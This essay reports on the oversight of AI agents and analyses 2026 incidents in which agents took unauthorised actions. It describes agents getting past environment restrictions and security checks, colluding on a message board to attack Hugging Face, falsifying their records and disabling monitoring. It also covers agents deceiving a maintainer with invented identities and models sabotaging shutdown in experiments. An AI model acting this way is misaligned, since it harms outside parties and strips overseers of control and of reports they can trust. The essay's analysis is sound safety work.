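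The experiment supports both Mitchell and colleagues' claim that repeated approvals wear people out and Anthropic's advice against requiring approval of every action. It doesn't show that the newer style of oversight works, because nobody asked the testers to watch a running agent and interrupt it.

### Asking people fewer questions

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 48 people supervised agents on live websites. It compared four arrangements that differed in how much people delegated and how closely they had to follow the work. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the arrangements built around a plan, but these arrangements didn't improve people's success at stepping in as much once a problematic action became visible.

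Reviewing a plan seems to help mainly by preventing trouble. People still need a way to recognise trouble when it happens, because being able to stop a system is little use to someone who doesn't realise they should. Chen and colleagues found that whether people intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need a person's judgment.

People also seem to engage more with plans than with single commands. In Anthropic's August figures, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. Neither figure measures how often users catch mistakes, since most commands are probably safe and people often reject a plan because they prefer another one. But reviewing a plan involves the kind of decision users are used to making. In the June study, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it.

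*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers' attention as something that runs out, and finds that escalating too many actions to them can reduce safety. Suppose, using Anthropic's catch rates, that an engineer catches 17% of the dangerous commands in the first 50 requests and 5% of those that come later. If four dangerous commands are spread evenly among 200 requests, she catches about 0.3 of them on average. If a filter shows her only 20 requests, including all four dangerous ones, she catches about 0.7. She might do better still, since she would have more reason to read each request carefully, but at the measured rate she would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

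### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, including the claim that people will learn to supervise agents just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while the user of an agent has to authorise one step in a process that is still under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adapt.

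The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives the objection some support. Participants fixed 28% of the silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. So people can improve quickly if they see their results. In ordinary work, though, a silent fault may go unnoticed for months.

Any extra alertness after a visible failure may also be brief. When a task with a silent fault came straight after one with a visible fault, participants fixed the silent fault in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But if one good result is enough to make reviewers less alert, they will be less alert most of the time when the agent is reliable.

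Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. But they point out that a tired person has to read the explanations too, and that an explanation can be wrong or make a bad action more persuasive. Better software also can't give a reviewer time to do her job if her employer rewards her for approving as much as possible.

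The last objection is that people won't need to oversee agents once developers have trained them to share their users' goals. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this is possible, and that training on people's preferences can reward agreeable answers that discourage scrutiny. The research institute Data & Society (2026) adds that failure is a normal part of how agents work, because an error can enter when an agent turns a goal into a plan or a plan into actions. Shared goals wouldn't prevent either kind of error, but they might make errors less harmful and so reduce the need for oversight.

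### Handing the checks to another system

Some companies are moving routine checks from people to software. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August, and in October it announced an extension to most of its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

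Automated supervisors can also watch a whole task instead of judging one command at a time. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI models as supervisors of other agents' live runs and scored the net damage each prevented over 87 runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 29.1 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, scored 27.5, a difference too small to show which is better. Gemini raised false alarms on two of 25 runs that were going well. Researchers could score human supervisors the same way, which would be a much better test of whether people can intervene in time than counting interruptions.

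Automated checks can also miss dangerous actions. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic's classifier at first missed 12% of deliberately difficult attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the main experiment. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

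Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible, because careful review is most likely to be worth the effort there. But it also recreates Bainbridge's problem. If software handles the routine decisions, engineers get less practice for the rare and difficult ones left to them.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers have people regularly do some of the work without AI, and plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers notice. The firm could plant 20 faults a month among the coding agent's changes, in a copy that never reaches customers. If the engineer caught four, her estimated catch rate would be 20%, but with so few faults the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. Six months of results would narrow that range considerably. The results would also give her the feedback that helped Dissanayake's participants.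 But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such testing is also workplace surveillance. If the firm used the results to judge her performance, she might learn to look for planted faults and neglect the real ones.

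## What the unauthorised actions of 2026 show

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute discovered that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions. These were not faults planted to test reviewers, and in the worst cases agents had acted outside their authorised scope for days before a person noticed.

Some people call these incidents loss of control, while others blame badly configured tests or agents that pursued a goal too literally. The difference matters because engineers can repair a faulty test, but a tendency in the model to break limits would be present in every product that uses the model. Three of the incidents left records detailed enough to compare these explanations.

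### A model that published its own results

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company let some staff use the model.

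In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to report results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the contest's rules, which ask entrants to post their results publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way past restrictions on its environment that should have blocked it and then published, whereas earlier models had given up when blocked.

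OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. This disclosure harmed nobody, but a withdrawal would have been just as useless if the model had published customers' records.

The conflicting instructions explain why the model tried to publish, but not why it spent an hour getting past a restriction. An employee in the same position would normally ask somebody.

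On another task, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security check blocked it, the model got around the check and told its user that it was doing so. A user who was reading along could have stopped it. OpenAI worries that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI had found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, so it trained this one to retain them.

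OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which had no effect only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported seeing no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

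Of the three cases, this one best supports monitored deployment. OpenAI noticed the unauthorised actions, halted the model, changed it and restarted it, so the company kept control throughout. But by the time OpenAI published this account, its agents in a different setting had already broken into another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the July attack mainly to an internal research model. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. It reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include the reasoning each agent wrote before it acted. When the investigators write that an agent "believed" or "wanted"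 something, they are describing this text.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to break into a target program through one specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another.

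About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of the research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but with its cyber safeguards switched off for the test.

Most of the dates below come from Wijk and colleagues. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports the 27 June alert, citing a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* gives the date Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Hindustan Times gives the date OpenAI detected it.

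| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI system, which they are also using to exchange messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI takes this for part of the test (California's allegation) |
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from agents causes an outage |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI investigates and replaces the system, which erases the messages |
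| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart of testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity |

### Why the agents attacked

According to their written reasoning, the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any answer obtained by a forbidden route, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's investigators, who could see only what the agents did on its systems, thought the agents were looking for reference solutions to the benchmark.

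Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

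The agents broke into a company to get around a rule they thought a scorer might enforce. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have handed in their answers and received full marks.

### Agents that held back

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One acknowledged this but continued, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

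One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because it judged the ethical risk too great, but it kept using stolen credentials. In a third case, an agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. One of them vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed.

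The agent that vetoed this plan has the same name as the one that found the credentials for Hugging Face and later opened the way into the company's servers. Its objection to an email was apparently sincere enough to stop the plan, but it didn't object to the break-in. Someone who had seen only the veto would have thought much too well of it.

No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents wrote that reporting wasn't their task, or that there was nobody to tell, and none looked for a way to report.

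### What the agents hid, and when people noticed

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified records of what the agent had done. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer. They also wrote frequently about evading automated security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI, but only rarely and weakly about evading people. This makes the concealment less alarming as a sign of the agents' aims. It is less reassuring to an engineer who has to rely on the record, because a false entry misleads her too.

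OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on the company's own technical account, that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. When OpenAI detected the suspicious activity, the July message board had existed for about eleven days and the break-in was eight days old. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its agents had used and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

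It is also unclear whether anyone at OpenAI stopped the attack. It lost most of its force early on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some external process ended them, but don't know which.

The damage was modest compared with what the agents could reach. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the benchmark. California alleges that the repairs still occupied the company's security team for two weeks.

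### AISI's 122 runs

The third case happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which seven models tried to break into practice networks. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

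In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

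Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 (about 3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These rates don't come from independent runs, because one agent left accounts, offers to collaborate and other material online, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are closer to one long incident than to 19 separate ones.

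The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and it stopped every run within about an hour of raising the alarm. This response was much faster than OpenAI's, but it came from general security monitoring, and nobody was watching the agents as they worked.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped from a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a test runs. The agents used internet access that AISI had given them so they could download tools. AISI hadn't told them to leave real people alone, so their limits were less explicit than in the other two cases, but few people would read access for downloading tools as permission to deceive a stranger. AISI also can't be sure when the agent understood that the people it was writing to were real.

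Of the three cases, AISI's is the clearest example of deception aimed at people. Its agent was trying to mislead a human reviewer, whereas the long-running model told its user what it was doing and the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mostly concerned with an automated scorer.

### Other cases in 2026

Anthropic had also reported that three Claude models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Harmful code that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems.

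OpenAI's disclosures continued through the autumn. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six under a new disclosure framework. A month later, OpenAI disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these critical, although it hadn't discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). On 21 October, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reported that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it. This is closer to active loss of control than a stray edit is, because monitoring is part of how people keep control.

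Also in October, agents impersonated staff and probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events during an alignment evaluation that involved an outside company, Trajectory Labs. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as people intend. The agents didn't reach any private data.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times reports that the agent never ran them and no email went out. It's debatable whether writing the scripts was itself an unauthorised action, but it was preparation for one. A person checking only the agent's effects would miss this kind of preparation.

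No one outside the companies knows how many incidents there have been. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 cases public. IBTimes UK points out that the figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

The complaint also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected it within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a person stepped in. If that is right, detection was much faster than in July, and most of the delay now came from stopping the agent.

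### Were the tests at fault?

There is a good case for blaming the tests. ExploitGym contained impossible tasks. Errors in some of AISI's prompts led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which the company's engineers gave a fictional target the name of a real, little-known website. In a handful of runs, models tried to get into the real site. In several of these tests, developers had also switched off safeguards that they leave on for ordinary customers.

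CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the instructions and software surrounding a model in ChatGPT can reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. A drop that large would make users much safer, but many failures could remain. If a model misbehaved in 5% of test runs, a hundredfold drop would leave one bad session in 2,000, and a popular product has millions of sessions. The figure is also OpenAI's own, and it is not evidence that the company's internal tests, where the July attack began, are safe.

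Faults in the tests can't be the whole explanation, as AISI itself accepts, because a faulty test creates an opportunity but doesn't determine what an agent does with it. In the vast majority of Irregular's runs, models stayed inside the simulation, although the unlucky name was present in all of them. At AISI, agents sometimes acted against real people even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

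collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. These agents were looking up information on the web, not taking hacking tests, and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers who found the posts think these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

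*We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes agents on Tencent's cloud platform that worked around a map service's protections and used credentials that other sites had exposed. They did this while answering everyday questions about places in China. Unlike a cybersecurity test, such questions don't invite an agent to look for ways past security measures.

### Did the agents take their goals too literally?

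A second explanation is that the agents were only trying to finish their tasks. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI calls its models' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. AISI says the fundamental reason for its agents' actions was to complete the task.

This explains a lot, but "literal" is the wrong word for agents that pursued a result and disregarded the instructions limiting how they could get it. The ExploitGym instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. An agent that took those words literally would have tried the weakness, found that it didn't work and stopped. OpenAI's long-running model likewise disregarded an instruction to post only on Slack.

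Some agents were willing to sacrifice their own scores to help other agents. On the July message board, several agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn something about the scorer. The others persuaded one agent to end its run while it still had a very large budget left.

This generosity has less dramatic explanations. Many of the volunteers expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. One OpenAI researcher also noted that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. But under either explanation, the behaviour is harder to predict from the task. An engineer who reads her agent's instructions can guess how it will complete them, but not what it will do for 1,200 other agents whose instructions she hasn't seen.

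### Was it loss of control?

A faulty test can cause a loss of control, though the two sides often argue as if an incident must be one or the other. If a mechanic fits the wrong brakes and a lorry runs away down a hill, the lorry is out of control, even though a lorry has no intentions.

The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a similar comparison in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). He asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and that he calls "an experiment that escaped the lab". People can agree that the worm's author lost control of it without believing that the worm had intentions. Schneier also asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law used to convict Morris. He adds that people would be treating the attack as an international crisis if the model had come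 from a Chinese company.

Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he didn't mean it to do so much damage, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay where they were. That difference might help OpenAI in court, but it doesn't affect whether anyone was in control.

By the definitions used here, the Hugging Face attack was a temporary loss of control over the agents involved. For days they took assignments from one another, while OpenAI didn't know what they were doing and couldn't direct them. The loss was partly passive, since people overlooked or misread several warnings, and partly active, since agents evaded automated checks and falsified records. Russell's description of the episode is therefore fair, as long as it isn't taken to mean the loss was permanent.

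AISI's case is milder. Its agents ran unsupervised for up to three days, but people stopped them within an hour of finding out, and the agents did not try to break out. OpenAI's long-running model committed clear breaches, but the company stayed in control. Giving all three cases the same label would hide the most useful difference between them, which is how long it took before somebody could intervene.

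### The trouble with "rogue"

Most headlines use a different label, "rogue". Techdirt objects that the word humanises agents and lumps separate problems together, and the records support much of that objection. Agents broke limits that they had written about in their own reasoning, and sometimes hid what they did. But the records don't show a shared goal of being free of people. The agents on the July message board, for example, were trying to get a passing grade.

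The word "rogue" also plays down the company's responsibility, because when an employee goes rogue, most of the blame falls on him. OpenAI chose the tasks, switched off the safeguards and restarted the tests after its agents had caused an outage. California's lawsuit accordingly accuses the company, not the agents, of creating a public nuisance. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. According to Inc. Russia, it replies that every large developer faces such risks and that the suit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem.

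Some of the affected organisations use the word "rogue" with reservations. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) puts it in quotation marks and lists unapproved edits, failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool, and millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no sign that agents had compromised its systems. Such a list is more useful than the label because readers can see which items are serious.

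Techdirt's argument has a limit, though, because it would be equally misleading to call the attack an ordinary software bug. The agents divided up the work among several hundred copies of themselves and vetoed an email on ethical grounds. People need some way to talk about what the agents wrote and did, and the term "unauthorised action" lets them do so without deciding whether anything like an intention lay behind it.

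### What training had to do with it

The records show what the agents did much more clearly than why they tended to do it. OpenAI has offered a few possible causes. It found that models forget instructions over long runs, which may have contributed to the failures of its long-running model. It suspects that the email scripts resulted from training models to resist prompt injections (hidden instructions in the material an agent reads), but says it is uncertain. The training in collaboration might explain why agents in July so readily took orders from one another.

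These causes apply to different incidents, and none explains everything. Forgetting can't explain why some agents wrote down that an attack was out of scope and then joined it. Training in collaboration might explain why they helped, but not why so few objected to what they were helping with.

OpenAI could perhaps correct the behaviour if it comes from one model's training. But if it comes from methods that all developers use, such as rewarding agents for finishing difficult tasks, better-built tests would only make it less visible. Anthropic's models did similar things, which suggests a common cause, though the two companies could have made separate mistakes.

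### How general the behaviour is

Outside researchers have found signs of similar activity before July, going back to at least 6 March. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, traced agents that used a web security service to get around restrictions on their internet access. Three times, the agents tried to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website. The researchers link at least some of this activity to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI.

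So the Hugging Face attack wasn't an isolated event. But nobody outside the companies knows how many agents ran without incident, so these discoveries can't be used to calculate a rate. AISI's figure of 10 runs out of 122 is unusual because the total is known, but those runs all came from one challenge with the safeguards off.

Only about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched joined the July attack, but most of the others never appeared on the message board. Among those active there during the attack, more than nine in ten took part. The low overall figure may therefore show only that the board was hard to find, not that most agents behaved well.

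Attribution is another obstacle. The Wikimedia Foundation says it took a lot of effort to investigate the activity on its sites and identify who was responsible. Operators of smaller websites may never find out that an agent visited, let alone whose it was.

### Limits on the investigators

Wijk and colleagues are frank about the limits of their inquiry. OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would help. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and couldn't run the research model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and its removals included some of the context about how it had trained that model.

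The investigation began as a two-day visit, and two further visits changed it substantially. For example, Wijk and colleagues at first thought a name that appeared all over the message board referred to a phase of a project. They didn't learn until the third visit that it belonged to one of the most important agents. If OpenAI hadn't invited them back, the published account would have been wrong about who was coordinating the work.

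The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to search and summarise them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They found no case of it lying to them, but aren't confident that they would have noticed.

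The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but an inquiry that depends on the goodwill of the company it investigates will always have this problem.

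Some officials have tried to force OpenAI to disclose more. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. California alleges that OpenAI responded to its demand for information with a 14-page letter about matters the company had already disclosed, and provided none of the documents the state requested.

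### Looking for root causes

METR had already described what an independent investigation of a misalignment incident could cover. The July inquiry answered many of METR's questions about what the agents did and wrote. It did not address whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training produced the behaviour and could correct it. An inquiry would have to answer these questions to find the root cause and to tell whether the fault lay in the test or the model.

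Investigators could fill this gap by running the same agents again with one thing changed at a time. They could remove the impossible tasks, tell the agents plainly to leave outside systems alone, or use a version of the model from before a particular stage of training. If the break-ins stopped when the tasks became solvable, the test would be the main cause, whereas if they stopped only with the earlier version, the main cause would be the training. OpenAI's replay of its long-running model was a small experiment of this kind, but it tested whether new safeguards caught the behaviour, not what caused it.

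OpenAI has since agreed to give outsiders more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This access is much closer to what a root-cause inquiry needs. However, Inc. Russia notes that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

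The new access is to OpenAI's current and future models. To fully explain the July attack, investigators would also need access to the research model behind most of it, but in August OpenAI told them that even its own researchers couldn't use that model.

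## Observable signs that a system is within or beyond human control

Investigators reconstructed the 2026 incidents after the agents had acted. A firm deciding how much freedom to give an agent needs signs it can check earlier. Nobody can observe control directly, but the firm can check, for example, whether the agent stops when an engineer tells it to, or whether its account of its work matches the log.

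### Meaningful human control

The debate on autonomous weapons offers one guide to choosing these signs. Many states and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that select their own targets, but designers had no detailed account of what that required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions that a system must meet to be under such control.

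A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. It meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in designing or using it can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracking depends on what a system would do in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learnt to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

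The firm's coding agent could have the same kind of fault. If it has never touched the billing repository, it may be respecting the firm's permissions, or it may never have had a task that needed the billing code. Its record would look the same either way. To find out whether it respects the permissions, the firm has to give it a task that needs the billing code while withholding permission to use it.

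Tracing can fail even when everybody means well. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a "responsibility gap", because nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use. A software firm has the same gap if a model's developer knows that the model sometimes oversteps, but the manager who answers for its work has never read the developer's warning.

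On this account, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but controls very little, while a designer who set sensible limits months ago may control much more. The account is weaker in one respect than the definition of control used here, because a system could respond to its designer's reasons, and have a designer who understands it, yet keep running for a week after somebody wanted it to stop. The signs therefore have to include whether people can stop a system and undo what it did.

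The signs below help to show whether people control a system, which they can do even while misusing it. For example, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it.

| Sign | Belongs mainly to | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within authorised scope when that blocks the task | The system | A clear statement of the scope |
| Stopping when told | The system | Someone with authority to give the order, and a way to prove it is genuine |
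| Asking when uncertain | The system | Someone able to answer |
| Reporting its own actions truthfully | The system | An independent record for comparison |
| Acting the same when it believes nobody is watching | The system | Tests that resemble ordinary work |
| Detecting, attributing and reversing its actions in time | People and institutions | Monitoring, clear responsibilities and backups |

The first five signs mostly test tracking, and the last mostly tests tracing. Truthful reporting helps with both, because nobody can understand a system from false records.

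### Staying within scope when that blocks the task

The firm could give its agent a checkout fault that nobody can repair without changing the billing code, and withhold permission to change it. The agent passes if it stops and explains the problem, and fails if it changes the billing code, even if the repair is correct. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, similarly want agents in settings such as power grids to respect hard limits even when goals conflict, information is incomplete or conditions change unexpectedly.

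An agent may pass the test only because it couldn't find a way out of its scope. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when a restriction blocked them, but its long-running model didn't. The firm should therefore check whether the agent tried to leave its scope, as well as whether it succeeded. The test also misses harm inside the scope, since an agent could delete every page without leaving the website repository.

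OpenAI has measured how often something close to this happens in real coding tasks from its own employees. In about one task in 400, according to Transformer, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results, so the measure combines breaches of scope with false reporting. OpenAI blamed the model's overeagerness to finish and its habit of reading instructions too permissively. If the firm's agent did this at the same rate, and each of its 300 daily changes counted as a task, its engineers would face about five such actions a week.

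An AI model's failure to stay within its authorised scope has already led a developer to hold back a release. In September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its scope in internal tests. A test of capability alone would not have revealed this problem.

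OpenAI released Sol even though it committed a breach in one task in 400, so developers don't treat this sign as a simple pass or fail. Somebody has to choose an acceptable rate, and the choice should depend on what the model can access. One breach in 400 tasks may be tolerable in a sealed copy of a website, but accepting that rate in a payroll system would be reckless.

### Stopping when told

Philosophers and computer scientists have written about shutdown for longer than about most of the other signs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone asks, doesn't try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The third condition matters because an agent that does nothing would easily meet the first two. Most experiments test only whether the agent shuts down when asked.

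Palisade Research ran the best-known of these experiments in 2025. A model worked through a series of maths problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, it learnt that its next request would trigger a shutdown. An obedient model would make the request anyway and be shut down before finishing, but some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

Thorstad reports Palisade's later figures for 13 models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. With instructions to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instructions added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over all other instructions.

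The main objection is that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro by the company's interpretability team. The team used a stricter measure, counting anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure, including an attempt to submit answers early. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

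| What the instructions said | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Gemini did not resist most when it faced replacement, and its resistance depended on whether it had finished its maths. Neither result is what one would expect from a model that wanted to survive. The team concluded that Gemini had been trying to complete its task, and that the experiment showed a risk of accidents more than a model pursuing its own aims. The clearer instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini. But the team did not claim its wording would work everywhere, and it found that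 Palisade's attempts at clear instructions worked less well than its own.

A commenter on the team's post replied that wanting to finish a task is exactly the reasoning that worries people. Shutdown would prevent an agent from finishing almost any task, so almost any task gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. A developer can suppress that reasoning in one situation with a clear instruction, but can't write an instruction for every situation.

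The two sides are partly answering different questions. The results count against a strong survival drive, but an engineer who orders an agent to stop needs it to stop, whatever its reason for continuing. The reason matters more when she chooses a remedy. If the instructions were ambiguous, she can rewrite them, but Grok 4's 67% is hard to explain by ambiguity alone.

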